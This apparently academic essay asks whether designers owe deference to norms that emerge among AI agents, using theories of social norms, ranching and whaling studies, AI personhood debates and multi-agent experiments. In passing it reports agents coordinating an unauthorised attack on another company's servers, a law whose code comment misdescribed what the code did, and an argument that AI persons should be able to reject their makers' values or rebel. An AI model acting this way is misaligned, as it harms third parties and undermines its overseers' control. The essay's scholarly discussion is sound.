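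A more modest account of joint commitment requires nothing like a contract. Members of a group share a norm if they believe in it, robustly intend that it guide all of them, and accept one another's right to criticise breaches on the group's behalf. People can acquire these attitudes just by growing up somewhere. If flatmates have a rule that everyone washes up the same night, any of them can complain about a dirty pan in a way that a neighbour who cares just as much about clean pans cannot. On this account, the French have no say over London's buses because Londoners never agreed to answer to them. A joint commitment may also deserve more weight than a private one, because a shared practice may disappear for everyone if enough people flout it, whereas a person can keep a private commitment whatever others do.

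The closest parallel among AI agents is the exchange about a promise on OpenAI's message board, where two agents behaved as though they were answerable to each other. But Gilbert accepts that members of a mafia can be jointly committed too, and she doesn't think the resulting obligations are moral. On the more modest account, the moral force comes from respect for the members' agency. Mutual accountability among AI agents therefore gives outsiders no moral reason to respect a norm unless the agents are already owed respect.

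### Do AI agents have commitments?

Valentini and these critics write only about people, so their arguments have to be extended to cover AI agents. An AI agent might have a commitment in Valentini's sense. On a common theory in the philosophy of mind, to want something is to have a mental representation with the right content and the right effects on behaviour. Some agents store their aims as sentences in memory and act on them. If a robot's memory contained the sentence "Everyone should wait for machines from the left", and the robot waited even when it was running late, it would have something very like a robust intention.

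Few agents have shown this kind of acceptance. Nothing in the naming game suggests that any agent thought the others ought to choose M. Small groups in that game pass Anagnou and Salge's three tests for a norm, but Valentini would probably call their behavior a habit, which her argument does not cover. The agents on the message board came closer, since they sometimes reminded one another of obligations. But they also ignored markers and overwrote one another's work, so many of their intentions were probably not robust.

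Even a robust intention would not be enough to give anyone a moral reason to respect a norm, because the duty Valentini describes is owed to persons, and their commitments only determine what it requires. If AI agents have no moral standing, a designer may need to consider their intentions to predict what they will do, but disregarding those intentions wrongs nobody.

Training raises a further doubt, because a developer shapes an agent's dispositions for the developer's own purposes, which looks like the kind of manipulation that makes a commitment inauthentic. If the agent endorses a norm on reflection, that may show only that the training worked, since the same training shaped how the agent reflects. Being shaped by others cannot be enough to make a commitment inauthentic, or hardly any human commitment would be authentic. But parents usually expect a child to question some of what they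 teach, whereas a developer may try to prevent an agent from questioning its training.

Emergent norms are in one respect less vulnerable to this objection than trained obedience is. Nobody at Meta wanted Llama 3.1 agents to prefer M to Q. The preference developed through the agents' interactions, not through an attempt to control them. But it arose from a quirk in how they responded to repeated failure, so a norm can be free of manipulation without expressing anything its followers care about.

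Valentini's theory applies more easily to the people who rely on an agents' norm. Suppose residents have grown used to the left-hand rule, think it is the right way to run a pavement, and complain when a robot pushes through. They are now committed to a norm that began among machines, and the firms owe it to them to give that norm some respect. Valentini counts people as supporters only if they value the norm itself or the practice it belongs to, so a customer who merely likes fast deliveries doesn't count, and neither does a firm that complies only out of respect for the residents. A designer who wants to know whether there is this kind of reason to respect an agents' norm would need to find out what people think of it, which the agents' logs would not record.

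### Doing one's share

Lovett's explanation of why norms bind starts from collective obligations, which a group has together, rather than from respect for the commitments of the norms' supporters. If a stranger is trapped under a log that takes five people to lift, no single passer-by has a duty to lift it, but five of them together do. Lovett thinks such obligations arise whenever people must coordinate to achieve something morally serious, such as preventing severe global warming or distributing important goods fairly.

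Groups find these obligations hard to meet because people favour themselves and their friends, and often don't know what everyone else is doing. But people absorb the norms around them and feel strongly about following them. British people, for example, feel terrible about jumping a queue even when they are about to miss a flight. Good norms are therefore often the most reliable way to meet a collective obligation, and Lovett argues that a group with a duty to achieve a goal generally has a duty to use the most reliable means. Each member must then do a fair share. In practice this means internalising the norm, which involves following it and holding others to it.

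The idea comes from John Rawls, who thought that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their part in it. Lovett drops the requirement that they benefit. On this theory, diners in New York ought to tip because tipping helps ensure that waiting staff earn enough, even though the diners gain little from the norm. Tokyo has no norm of tipping, so nobody there has this duty.

By Lovett's test, a norm has this force only if the group would achieve the goal less well under whatever was likely to replace it. A pointless rule creates no duty, and neither does a useful rule with a trivial aim. If neighbours set up a community radio station and decide that everyone must run it for a day, someone who enjoys the broadcasts still has no duty to take a turn, because relieving mild boredom isn't morally serious. But when several norms would serve a serious goal equally well, people should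 follow the one that exists where they are.

Lovett doesn't discuss AI either, but the theory could give an agents' norm moral force even if the agents have no moral standing, because the obligations would belong to the people who run them. Robots that jam a crossing can block the ramp that a wheelchair user needs, and keeping pavements passable is a serious goal that no firm can achieve alone. If the left-hand rule prevents jams, and chaos would follow without it, each firm has a duty to keep its robots following the rule. The firm with the badly placed depot has this duty too, even though its rivals gain more. If the rule only made parcels arrive sooner, no firm would have such a duty. On the message board, ownership markers and vetoes partly served an unauthorised attack on another company's servers, so the fair-share theory gives nobody a reason to uphold them for that purpose.

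This is a good argument against one firm changing its robots alone, but a much weaker one against all the firms changing together. If they have agreed to switch overnight to a right-hand rule that keeps the ramps clearer, the likely replacement is better than the existing rule, so the existing rule fails Lovett's test and there is no longer a duty to uphold it. The agency-respect view could still provide a reason to keep the existing rule, but only if somebody who is owed respect is committed to it. Whether agents' acceptance of a norm is a reason in its own right therefore depends on their moral standing, while the duty to do one's share does not.

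The fair-share theory also relies on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents. Lovett thinks we need norms partly because nobody can directly change what everyone cares about. A designer can do something close to that with AI agents, as Moltbook did by changing the checklist its agents carried out. A designer who controls every agent can often write a better rule than the norm the agents developed, and then preserving that norm isn't the most reliable means to any end. The theory applies best where many firms run agents in the same space and none can instruct the others' agents.

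Both theories may also be too ambitious. Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions the value of seeking one moral principle that covers everything from queueing and football's offside rule to the law. Agents' norms may be just as varied. A rule that keeps ramps clear could bind firms as part of a shared duty, while residents' attachment to another of the robots' habits gives a separate, weaker reason to leave that habit alone.

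### If agents had moral standing

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. If AI agents were moral patients but could not form commitments, designers would have to consider whether overriding a norm made them worse off. The agents' acceptance of the norm might be evidence of what was good for them, but it would not itself be a reason to respect the norm. Similarly, the parading neighbour's happiness might give passers-by a reason that the neighbour's conviction doesn't.

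AI persons would have a stronger claim to have their norms respected. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) uses "person" for an AI system with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it can suffer, reason and flourish as people do. The main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants nothing more than to serve the child she belongs to. Klara is content, but Schwitzgebel considers it an atrocity to design a person who cannot value herself as an equal. Schwitzgebel argues that AI persons should be able to reject the values their makers prefer, and even to rebel if people oppress them badly enough. They should also have a long period of development to explore their own values, as humans should before settling on a career.

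If AI agents were persons of this kind, a designer could not treat the rules they had worked out among themselves as mere settings. Training would also make their consent to losing those rules harder to rely on. If a company trained agents to give up a norm on request, they would agree cheerfully, but on Schwitzgebel's argument their cheerfulness would not make the company's conduct acceptable. Doubt about whether a trained agent's attitudes are authentic weakens both its endorsement of a norm and its agreement to give the norm up.

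*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise concludes that trying to control and align AI systems may be ethically untenable if they are persons, who might reflect on their aims and change them. But even if they are persons, not all of their norms would deserve respect. Gang members are persons, yet nobody has a duty to respect a gang's rules about whom to rob. Nobody would have a duty to respect an agreement among AI persons to attack another company's servers either.

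Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is a person, and Schwitzgebel expects the question to remain unresolved for at least twenty years. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), he describes the resulting choice as catastrophic. Granting such systems full rights could sacrifice human interests for things that have none, while withholding rights could gravely wrong persons. The stakes are usually lower for a single norm. Leaving the left-hand rule alone adds two seconds to each crossing, so even a small chance that the robots are persons might be some reason to leave it. But by Valentini's account the duty to respect such a norm could be weak even among humans, and uncertainty about the robots' moral standing weakens it further, so it would not justify keeping a rule that blocked wheelchair ramps.

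Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, try to avoid the question of what AI systems really are. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can divide up and confer to solve practical problems. Courts can arrest a ship and order its sale to pay for harm it has caused, because its owners may be out of reach. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither arrangement required anyone to think the ship or river was conscious. An AI system that earned enough to pay for its own servers might outlive its owner, and the law could then similarly make its funds available to those it harmed.

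On this approach, a community could let a group of agents keep some of its internal rules without giving the agents votes or a right to welfare. People would first have to decide that the agents' acceptance should count, so the arrangement would be much closer to ratification than to deference. The approach also cannot show that a designer who refused to give agents this standing had wronged them. Leibo and colleagues see little use in asking what an AI system is in its essence, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks that whether its makers have created a slave may depend on whether the system is owed respect.

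Granting agents moral standing would also raise the problem of counting them. *Strange Intelligence* (2026) considers beings that can divide and merge at will, and points out that individual rights presuppose stable, countable persons. AI agents may be similarly hard to count, since a company can run many copies of one model and shut most of them down an hour later. For Valentini, a norm exists only if enough people accept it. If a firm started ten thousand copies of its robots' software, all committed to the right-hand rule, it would be unclear whether the rule had gained ten thousand supporters, one or none.

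## Does the usefulness of unplanned norms justify deferring to them?

Even if nobody owes the agents any respect, a designer could have a reason to keep their norm, because it may work better than the designer's replacement. Suppose the delivery firms calculate that a right-hand rule would save two seconds at each crossing and agree to switch overnight. The left-hand rule has lasted for months, which may be a sign that the calculation leaves something out. Perhaps robots that give way to the left tend to stop where a pushchair can still get past, and nobody at the firms has noticed.

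On this argument, a norm's survival is evidence that the norm is good. Designers therefore have a reason to hesitate before replacing it, even when they can switch every robot at once without risking collisions. But they have this reason only while they don't know whether the replacement would be better. If the firms checked for pushchairs and everything else that matters, and the right-hand rule still proved better, this argument would give them no reason to keep the old rule.

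### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for such deference in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979). He distinguished orders arranged for a purpose, such as an army, from orders that grow out of many people's separate decisions, such as a language or a market. He thought that much of the law had grown in the second way. In his account, people came to expect certain conduct from one another and took their disputes to judges, who put into words the rules people were already following.

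A good rule has to suit many facts, and Hayek's argument starts from the idea that knowledge of those facts is scattered among many people. Each person knows a little about their own circumstances, much of that knowledge soon goes out of date, and people often act on things they couldn't explain. No planner can gather all this knowledge, but daily use still tests a rule against the facts. When the rule causes trouble, people bend it or drop it, and groups with better rules prosper and attract imitators. A rule that survives may therefore suit facts that nobody could list, not even the people who follow it. Anyone who replaces it with a rule of their own may lose that advantage without knowing it was there.

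Hayek thought that law that develops without a plan sometimes develops in a bad direction, and that legislators then have to correct it. He suggested that the most common cause was one class having controlled the law's development, as in the law between landlords and tenants.

### Ranchers and whalers

The fieldwork that people most often set beside Hayek's abstract argument concerns stray cattle. Most of Shasta County, in northern California, is "open range", where cattle owners are not liable if their animals wander by accident onto unfenced land. The county's supervisors can "close" an area, which makes owners there liable for any damage. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours would use their land in the same way under either rule, because they would strike a deal. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County in the early 1980s to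 see what neighbours really did.

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, reported that the legal rule indeed made no difference, but only because neighbours ignored it. Nearly all of them thought owners should be responsible for their animals, whether the range was open or closed. Someone who found a stray would phone the owner, who was expected to fetch it promptly and apologise. Neighbours put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of what they owed each other, including over matters such as fences and water. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down the offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

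Neighbours who repeatedly let their cattle stray first faced gossip. Victims then drove the animals somewhere inconvenient or threatened to shoot them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, although killing the animals would have been a crime. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing cattle.

In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson built a general theory on this study. As Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* summarises it, close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise the welfare "of the members of the group". A group is close-knit if its members deal with one another repeatedly, hear who did what, and share power widely enough for each to punish the others informally. These conditions matter because they let a person who expects to lose from a rule resist it, and the others will notice.

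The theory covers only the welfare of the group's members. In Shasta County the mental accounts worked among neighbours, but a driver who hit a cow at night was usually a stranger who had no such account with the owner, so the law mattered much more. Cattle owners feared the closing of the range mainly because it would weaken their legal position after a collision, and the rare prosecutions over stray cattle concerned danger to motorists.

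The Shasta study also shows more about who makes the rules than about how good they are. Ellickson watched neighbours settle disputes without the law, but did not measure whether different norms would have made them better off. The whaling industry provides more useful evidence about the content of norms. *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) examines how eighteenth- and nineteenth-century whalers decided who owned a whale that two ships had chased.

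British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and docile. Under their rule, a whale belonged to whichever boat had it on a line, and anyone could take one that broke free. This was simple to apply and usually rewarded the crew that had done the hardest work. But sperm whales dive deeper and fight harder, so lines often broke or had to be cut. American crews hunting them tended to use a different rule, under which the first crew to fix a harpoon in a whale owned it for as long as they kept up the chase. That rule led to more arguments about whether a chase was still on, but crews could lose a line without losing their claim. Sperm whales also swim in schools, and the rule let a crew strike several before securing any.

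Whalers on Cape Cod killed finback whales with explosive lances. The whales sank and washed ashore days later. By local custom, the whaler kept the carcass and paid a small reward to whoever found it on the beach.

A legislator in London or Boston could easily have chosen one rule for all whales and got it wrong. The whalers' norms show the kind of local fit that Hayek's argument predicts. Ellickson admits that explanations after the event can be too pat, and that the theory could not have picked out the exact rules in advance. It could have excluded some, such as a rule giving the whale to whoever held it last, however they got it. No whalers adopted that rule, under which a ship would do best by waiting for another crew to tire the whale out and then pulling it away with a stronger line.

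The same whalers hunted whales so heavily that they had to keep moving to more remote seas. None of their norms limited catches or protected young whales. A quota would have required knowledge of whale breeding and a way to monitor ships worldwide, which informal norms could hardly supply. Ellickson suggests that whalers in southern New England may also have had a financial reason to take the whales quickly, because ships from Japan or the American South might otherwise have taken them later. A norm can enrich a group's members while outsiders lose more than the members gain.

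### Judging the incentives instead of the norm

Courts faced a version of the designer's problem whenever whalers sued. In the dozen or so British and American cases that Ellickson found, judges deferred to whatever custom the parties could prove. The judge in the Cape Cod case did so because an industry had grown up under the rule and because the rule had "the general acquiescence of a whole community interested to dispute it". The second reason is much stronger, since an industry can also grow by passing its costs to others, but people who are losing from a rule and are able to fight it usually do.

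Cooter (1996), in *Decentralized Law for a Complex Economy*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test for courts. As an economy becomes more complex, specialised trades develop norms that judges are poorly placed to assess. Cooter therefore proposed a structural approach, in which the judge first establishes that a trade has the norm, then identifies the incentives that produced it, and then asks whether such incentives tend to produce good norms. If they do, the judge enforces the norm without working out its costs and benefits. In examining the incentives, the judge mainly checks whether the people who shaped the norm also bore its effects.

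Designers might find the test attractive for the same reason. The firms would have to compare the left-hand rule with every serious alternative, on every kind of street, to judge it directly, whereas the structural test would have them ask whose behaviour produced the rule, whom it affects, and whether those people or machines could push back. Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, thinks some such inquiry is unavoidable because nobody can reliably measure how efficient a particular norm is.

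Charny is less confident about what the inquiry will find. Many of the norms that lawyers admire come from trade bodies, and a small group with a common interest often dominates such a body. A trade body can therefore appear to govern itself and still fail Cooter's test. One of Charny's cases is a Japanese scheme in which manufacturers earn a safety label by meeting standards that a panel of experts has set. If consumers understood the label, their choices would reward the right level of safety. But there was no evidence that consumers knew the standards, so manufacturers may have gained from the scheme whether or not it protected anyone.

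### Bad norms in close-knit groups

Cooter's test gives a designer a reason to defer only if sound incentives reliably produce good norms. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, denies that they do, even in the close-knit groups that Ellickson describes and even if only members' interests count. He blames unequal information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition, any of which can keep a group from finding the rule that serves it best.

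Ellickson's own interviews contain examples involving concealment and tradition. In one, a rancher's cattle turned up on a neighbour's land and the rancher acted as though they had strayed, but the neighbour later found a block of salt that somebody had put out for them. Mental accounts don't work when one side can hide what it did. In the other, cattle owners rebuked a man for paying damages to someone whose land his animals had entered, because they thought it set an unfortunate precedent. Refusing money may have kept the peace, as Ellickson's theory would suggest, but the custom also suited owners of large herds better than neighbours who grew vegetables.

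Norms are also slow to change. A legislature can change a law with the agreement of a fairly small number of people who meet regularly, whereas a norm changes only when many people change how they react to one another. Posner grants that norms also have an advantage in this respect, because everyone who approves or disapproves of others' conduct takes a direct part in making them.

Posner concludes that the state's rules will often be better than a group's norms. For AI agents, designers would take the state's place, and they are not impartial. The firm that wants a right-hand rule, for example, wants it because its depot is badly placed. A council choosing a rule for the pavements could also be biased. Posner describes the standard economic argument that legislators favour small groups with a lot to gain, because those groups lobby hardest, and the same could happen in a council. Showing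 that agents' norms are often flawed is therefore not enough to justify overriding them. The designer's replacement has to be better than the norm after allowing for the designer's own interests.

A result from evolutionary theory is a stronger objection to the argument from survival. Biologists have long found it hard to explain cooperation in large groups. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), models in which people repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a common good predict that cooperation will rarely evolve in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close relatives. In those models, people can respond to a freeloader only by ceasing to contribute, which also hurts everyone else.

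Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled groups whose members could punish freeloaders and anyone who failed to punish them. Punishment could sustain cooperation in much larger groups, but it could also sustain almost any other behaviour.

A simplified version shows why. Let *c* be what it costs an agent to follow a rule, *k* what it costs to punish someone who breaks it, and *p* the penalty that the rest of the group imposes for either failing. Once nearly everyone enforces the rule, an agent does best to follow it and to punish others if

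*p* > *c* + *k*

This condition does not depend on whether the rule benefits the group. Suppose the robots had come to expect one another to spin before each crossing. Spinning takes 5 seconds, blocking a robot that hasn't spun takes 3, and a robot that fails to do either when expected loses 20 seconds because the others block it. Every robot would keep spinning and blocking, although they would all save time if they all stopped.

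If a norm is enforced by punishment, its survival is therefore no evidence that it is useful. The simulation in which vengeful agents cheated and then punished anyone who punished cheating shows that punishment can sustain a bad norm among language models. The result also exposes a tension in Ellickson's theory, because a close-knit group can use punishment to uphold bad norms as firmly as good ones.

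Hayek's argument had a second filter, competition between groups. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of theories on which people are disposed to learn whatever norms surround them, and cooperative norms spread because groups that have them outdo groups that don't. It contrasts these with theories on which a psychology for cooperation is part of human nature everywhere. If the spinning robots had to compete with a fleet that didn't spin, their firm would lose business and the habit would probably disappear. How much a designer can learn from a norm's survival depends on whether anything would have removed the norm if it had been bad, and perhaps nothing would have in a town where every robot follows the same rule.

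### Twenty robots and sixty pedestrians

Competition between groups still wouldn't protect outsiders, since a group can win by making things worse for them. Suppose twenty delivery robots on a busy street have learned to travel nose to tail down the middle of the pavement. Each saves one minute an hour because it doesn't have to keep swerving round the others. Sixty pedestrians on the same street have to step aside or wait for the column to pass, and each loses half a minute an hour.

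| | Number | Effect on each, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots** | 20 | 1 minute gained | 20 minutes gained |
| **Pedestrians** | 60 | ½ minute lost | 30 minutes lost |
| **Everyone** | | | 10 minutes lost |

If the minutes count equally, the rule does more harm than good. Yet it may be what Ellickson's theory predicts. The robots meet constantly, can see what the others do, and can each block one that leaves the line, so they may have found the best possible rule for themselves. The pedestrians' loss is an external cost, meaning one that falls on those who had no part in making the rule, and it had no influence on how the rule developed.

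A minute of a robot's time may not be worth the same as a minute of a person's. The rule would break even if a robot-minute were worth one and a half pedestrian-minutes, which seems unlikely for parcels but could be true for urgent medicines. The result also depends on the number of pedestrians. If the minutes are valued equally, the rule would break even with forty pedestrians and save five minutes an hour overall on a quiet street with thirty. The robots would form the same column on both streets, because what they learn doesn't depend on the pedestrians.

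If bargaining cost nothing, as in Coase's argument, the pedestrians would pay the firms a sum worth between 20 and 30 minutes of time to break up the column, and both sides would gain. But sixty strangers on their way to work won't organise a collection to save half a minute each. Ranchers and farmers could settle such disputes because they would be dealing with each other for years.

Cooter's test handles this case well. The robots made the rule and the pedestrians bear much of the burden, so a court or council applying the test would not defer to it, and could decide this without timing anyone. It would also decline to defer on the quiet street, where the rule does some good, but this mistake does little harm. Somebody would then have to judge the rule on its merits, and a council that did so would probably still allow the column on the quiet street.

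New firms, as well as pedestrians, could be outsiders to these norms. When courts considered enforcing the norms of early internet users, Lemley objected that such norms neglect effects on third parties and can shut people out when everyone needs to use the same standard. If established fleets made way only for robots that gave a certain signal, a new firm might be unable to use the pavements, and the established firms would have little reason to object.

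### Are groups of AI agents close-knit?

AI agents can satisfy the condition of repeated dealings far more easily than ranchers can, since two robots may meet more often in a week than two neighbours do in a decade. But Hayek's argument depends on how many alternatives the agents try. A rule that spreads as quickly as the winning letters did in the naming game has had little chance to fail, and repeating it, however often, doesn't strengthen the case for it if no agent ever tries another way and compares the results.

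For unplanned norms to be useful, the agents must also expect to meet again. American whalers had settled disputes among themselves for a century, but between 1852 and 1862 they began suing one another over whales from a single sea near Siberia. Ellickson suggests that the industry had begun to decline, and that captains who expected few further voyages saw less reason to cooperate. Many AI agents are in that position because they stop running when their task is done. Most agents that posted on Moltbook never went back to their own threads, so they had few lasting relationships to protect.

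Shared information can also help agents enforce norms on one another. Ranchers relied on gossip and memory, whereas software can log every encounter. But the log doesn't help the agents with enforcement if only the firm can read it. The agents also need to know whom they are dealing with, and on OpenAI's message board they often couldn't be sure.

Twenty identical robots may be equally able to block one another, but if one firm owns fifteen of them, the resulting rule may suit that firm and not the other owners. A firm could also program its robots always to give way, perhaps for safety. Those robots would then have no means of resisting a rule that worked against them, unlike ranchers, who could drive off a neighbour's bull.

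Shared training is a problem that Ellickson's groups never had. When twenty ranchers from different families settle on a practice, their agreement draws on twenty sets of experiences and twenty ways of interpreting them. Twenty copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when judgements are correlated. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

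*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *r* at 0.5, twenty agents are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand agents are worth 2.0. Adding more copies can never raise the figure above 1/*r*.

Their agreement still has some value. Hayek had in mind mostly knowledge of particular circumstances, and copies of the same model encounter different circumstances on different streets. One robot learns that a corner floods, another that a café puts its tables out at noon. Shared training does less harm to this kind of information than to the way agents interpret it. If every copy mistakes a person standing still for a lamp post, months of experience across the town may not correct the error, and a norm could form around it.

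A rule's popularity is weaker evidence of its usefulness when agents adopt it because others have it. The groups that agreed on "k" or "z" became unanimous without learning whether either was better. Firms also copy software between fleets, so a rule that one fleet learned on wide pavements could reach fifty towns with narrow ones in an afternoon. Its popularity would then reflect a single trial. People copy one another too, but rarely so exactly or so fast.

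A designer may also know much more than Hayek's planner could. The firms have a record of every crossing, and they can simulate a right-hand rule before trying it. A designer that wrote the agents' goals also knows what they are trying to achieve. Charny points out that Hayek's argument went beyond planners' lack of data. Hayek thought it makes no sense to speak of people's preferences until they have chosen, so no data collected beforehand could replace their choices. That argument is weak for a robot whose maker decided how to score its deliveries, but stronger for the residents, who may not know how they feel about a column of robots until one passes their door.

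The case for deference is therefore strongest for a rule that affects only the agents and their owners, that has beaten real alternatives, and that agents with different training arrived at separately. A rule for sharing chargers at a depot might meet this description, but the column on the busy pavement does not, however long it has lasted. The robots' designers could score each robot on the delays it causes pedestrians as well as on its own. If the pedestrians' 30 minutes of delay per hour were divided equally among the twenty robots, each robot's score would include a minute and a half of it, more than the minute the robot gains from the column. Robots that learned from that score would have a reason to find a different rule.

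## Do AI agents make good rules when left to make them?

In most experiments on whether AI agents make good rules, agents debate and vote on written laws, or a program searches for the best ones. The delivery robots' left-hand rule arose without any proposal or vote, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about norms like it. A group of agents might write sensible laws and still fall into bad habits, or settle into a decent routine despite being unable to agree on a law.

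A few experiments come closer to the robots' situation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates agents that share a resource without any stated reward for particular actions. They can copy successful peers, punish one another and see what happens to the resource. Some models sustained cooperation and formed norms much better than others. Anagnou and Salge describe a similar contrast in a game where agents could give up resources to punish others. Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. These results suggest that the success of a group of AI agents depends on the model as well as on the close-knit structure that Ellickson's theory emphasises.

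### A fishery with laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents a lake to fish for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round. If it catches fewer, it draws on its savings, and if those run out it starves and leaves the game for good. The fish that remain double each round, up to the lake's capacity of 100, so a full lake can supply 50 a round indefinitely.

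The agents could only talk in half of the main runs, and could also pass laws in the other half. An agent proposed a law as a short computer program that could cap catches, move savings or remove a member. Software tested the law on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and a law that won a majority then ran automatically every round. Rehm tested eight models five times each in three settings, and counted a run as a success if the group reached the twelfth round and nobody had starved.

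| Setting | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents' needs | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Duress** | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Fatal scarcity** | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, all five agents could survive only if they saved some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, fishing alone could support only four.

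Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time (*p* = .035). But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, and each added another chance of a false positive. Correcting for this raises *p* to .211, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of an effect. Results also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded without laws and succeeded in four runs out of five with them, whereas Mistral Small 4 succeeded in three runs without laws and one with them.

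The groups without laws could still discuss how much to catch, so they could have developed informal norms of restraint. If the improvement is real, it favours legislation over discussion alone. Agents writing their own laws still failed in a quarter of the runs, and a designer could have done well here with a single line of code capping each agent's catch at ten fish. That cap would have kept the total catch at or below 50, and every agent that caught at least seven would have survived.

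When resources were scarce, agents often proposed shrinking the group and then voted the proposal down. Across the three settings, 16.9 per cent of proposals would have immediately removed a member. Only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits.

Two changes to the fatal setting each raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. One let the models reason at length before they proposed and voted. The other started the group with 100 fish in a common treasury, which agents could share out by law. All eleven groups that succeeded after reasoning at length did so by removing members, whereas ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five. Rehm's measure scores these outcomes equally because it counts starvation as failure but not expulsion.

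In the only success in the ordinary fatal setting, the agents voted three to two for a law that removed four of them, including its author. A comment in the law's code described a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Voters saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the code, so they could not check that description.

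### How the ballot changed the vote

Rehm noticed that agents were more willing to pass a law removing agents if it took effect later. To test this, Rehm took a law that one group had enacted and put edited versions of it to individual voters, in about 2,400 ballots. When the stock of fish falls to a certain level, the law limits everyone's catch and then removes any agent that cannot support itself.

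In one version, the trigger was above the current stock, so the law would take effect at once, and the ballot named the agent it would remove. Voters approved this version 8.3 per cent of the time. In another, the trigger was so low that nothing would happen until a future crisis, and the ballot listed no effects. Approval rose to 54.7 per cent. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not simply overlooked it. Showing voters the full code instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions, but they still approved the delayed one about eight times as often.

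A follow-up separated the delay from the naming:

| | Ballot does not name the agent | Ballot names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal now** | 15.0% approve | 9.3% approve |
| **Removal in a future crisis** | 55.0% approve | 33.0% approve |

The delay made a bigger difference than naming, which mattered mainly when the voter was the one at risk. In the delayed version, naming cut approval of the voter's own removal by 38.6 percentage points and approval of another agent's removal by 5.5.

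Some of this is reasonable, because a delayed removal may never happen. In the main experiment, only 24 of the 66 delayed laws that agents enacted were in runs that later removed anyone. People also often think it fairer to agree on emergency rules before anyone knows who will suffer. But these voters could have worked out who would suffer, because the ballot showed which agent was falling short. A delayed removal may also come too late to help the group. All seven groups that first removed a member in rounds one to three succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in round seven or later. Those numbers are small, and groups that act early may be healthier to begin with.

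A separate test used a simpler law that removed one named agent. When scarcity was fatal, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a note that praised sacrifice for the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time after one that told them to put their own survival first. The first note also promised a reward for sacrifice, so a change of tone alone would probably have produced a smaller difference. Even so, a vote among agents is poor evidence that a rule is good if the ballot's wording and layout can decide the result. People who approve agents' norms from a summary would face a similar problem, since its wording could sway them.

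### Rules from a search

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive figures for machine-made rules. In its experiment, two teams of three agents share a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. One team needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares next to it and takes one action per turn. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two can survive.

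Kumar and colleagues gave each set of rules a stability score:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

Here *P* is the share of the two projects that the teams complete, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* measures attacks and thefts on a scale from 0 to 1. With two survivors out of six, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 0.6.

The search began with instructions for agents to sabotage their opponents. A language model repeatedly revised these rules based on their scores, and the program kept the better versions for further revision. Kumar and colleagues compared the winning rules with a constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt and with three maxims from human designers: be helpful, be harmless, be honest.

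| Rules | Projects completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolved by search** | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |
| **Written by a model** | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| **Human maxims** | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |

Survival was the same under all three, so nearly all of the difference is in productivity. The evolved rules require agents to immediately deposit any resource their team needs, and to broadcast a message only when they find a rich supply. Messages and gifts made up 62.2 per cent of agents' actions under the maxims, compared with 0.9 per cent under the evolved rules. One agent carrying wood stopped to announce where it had found it, because it thought honesty required sharing information.

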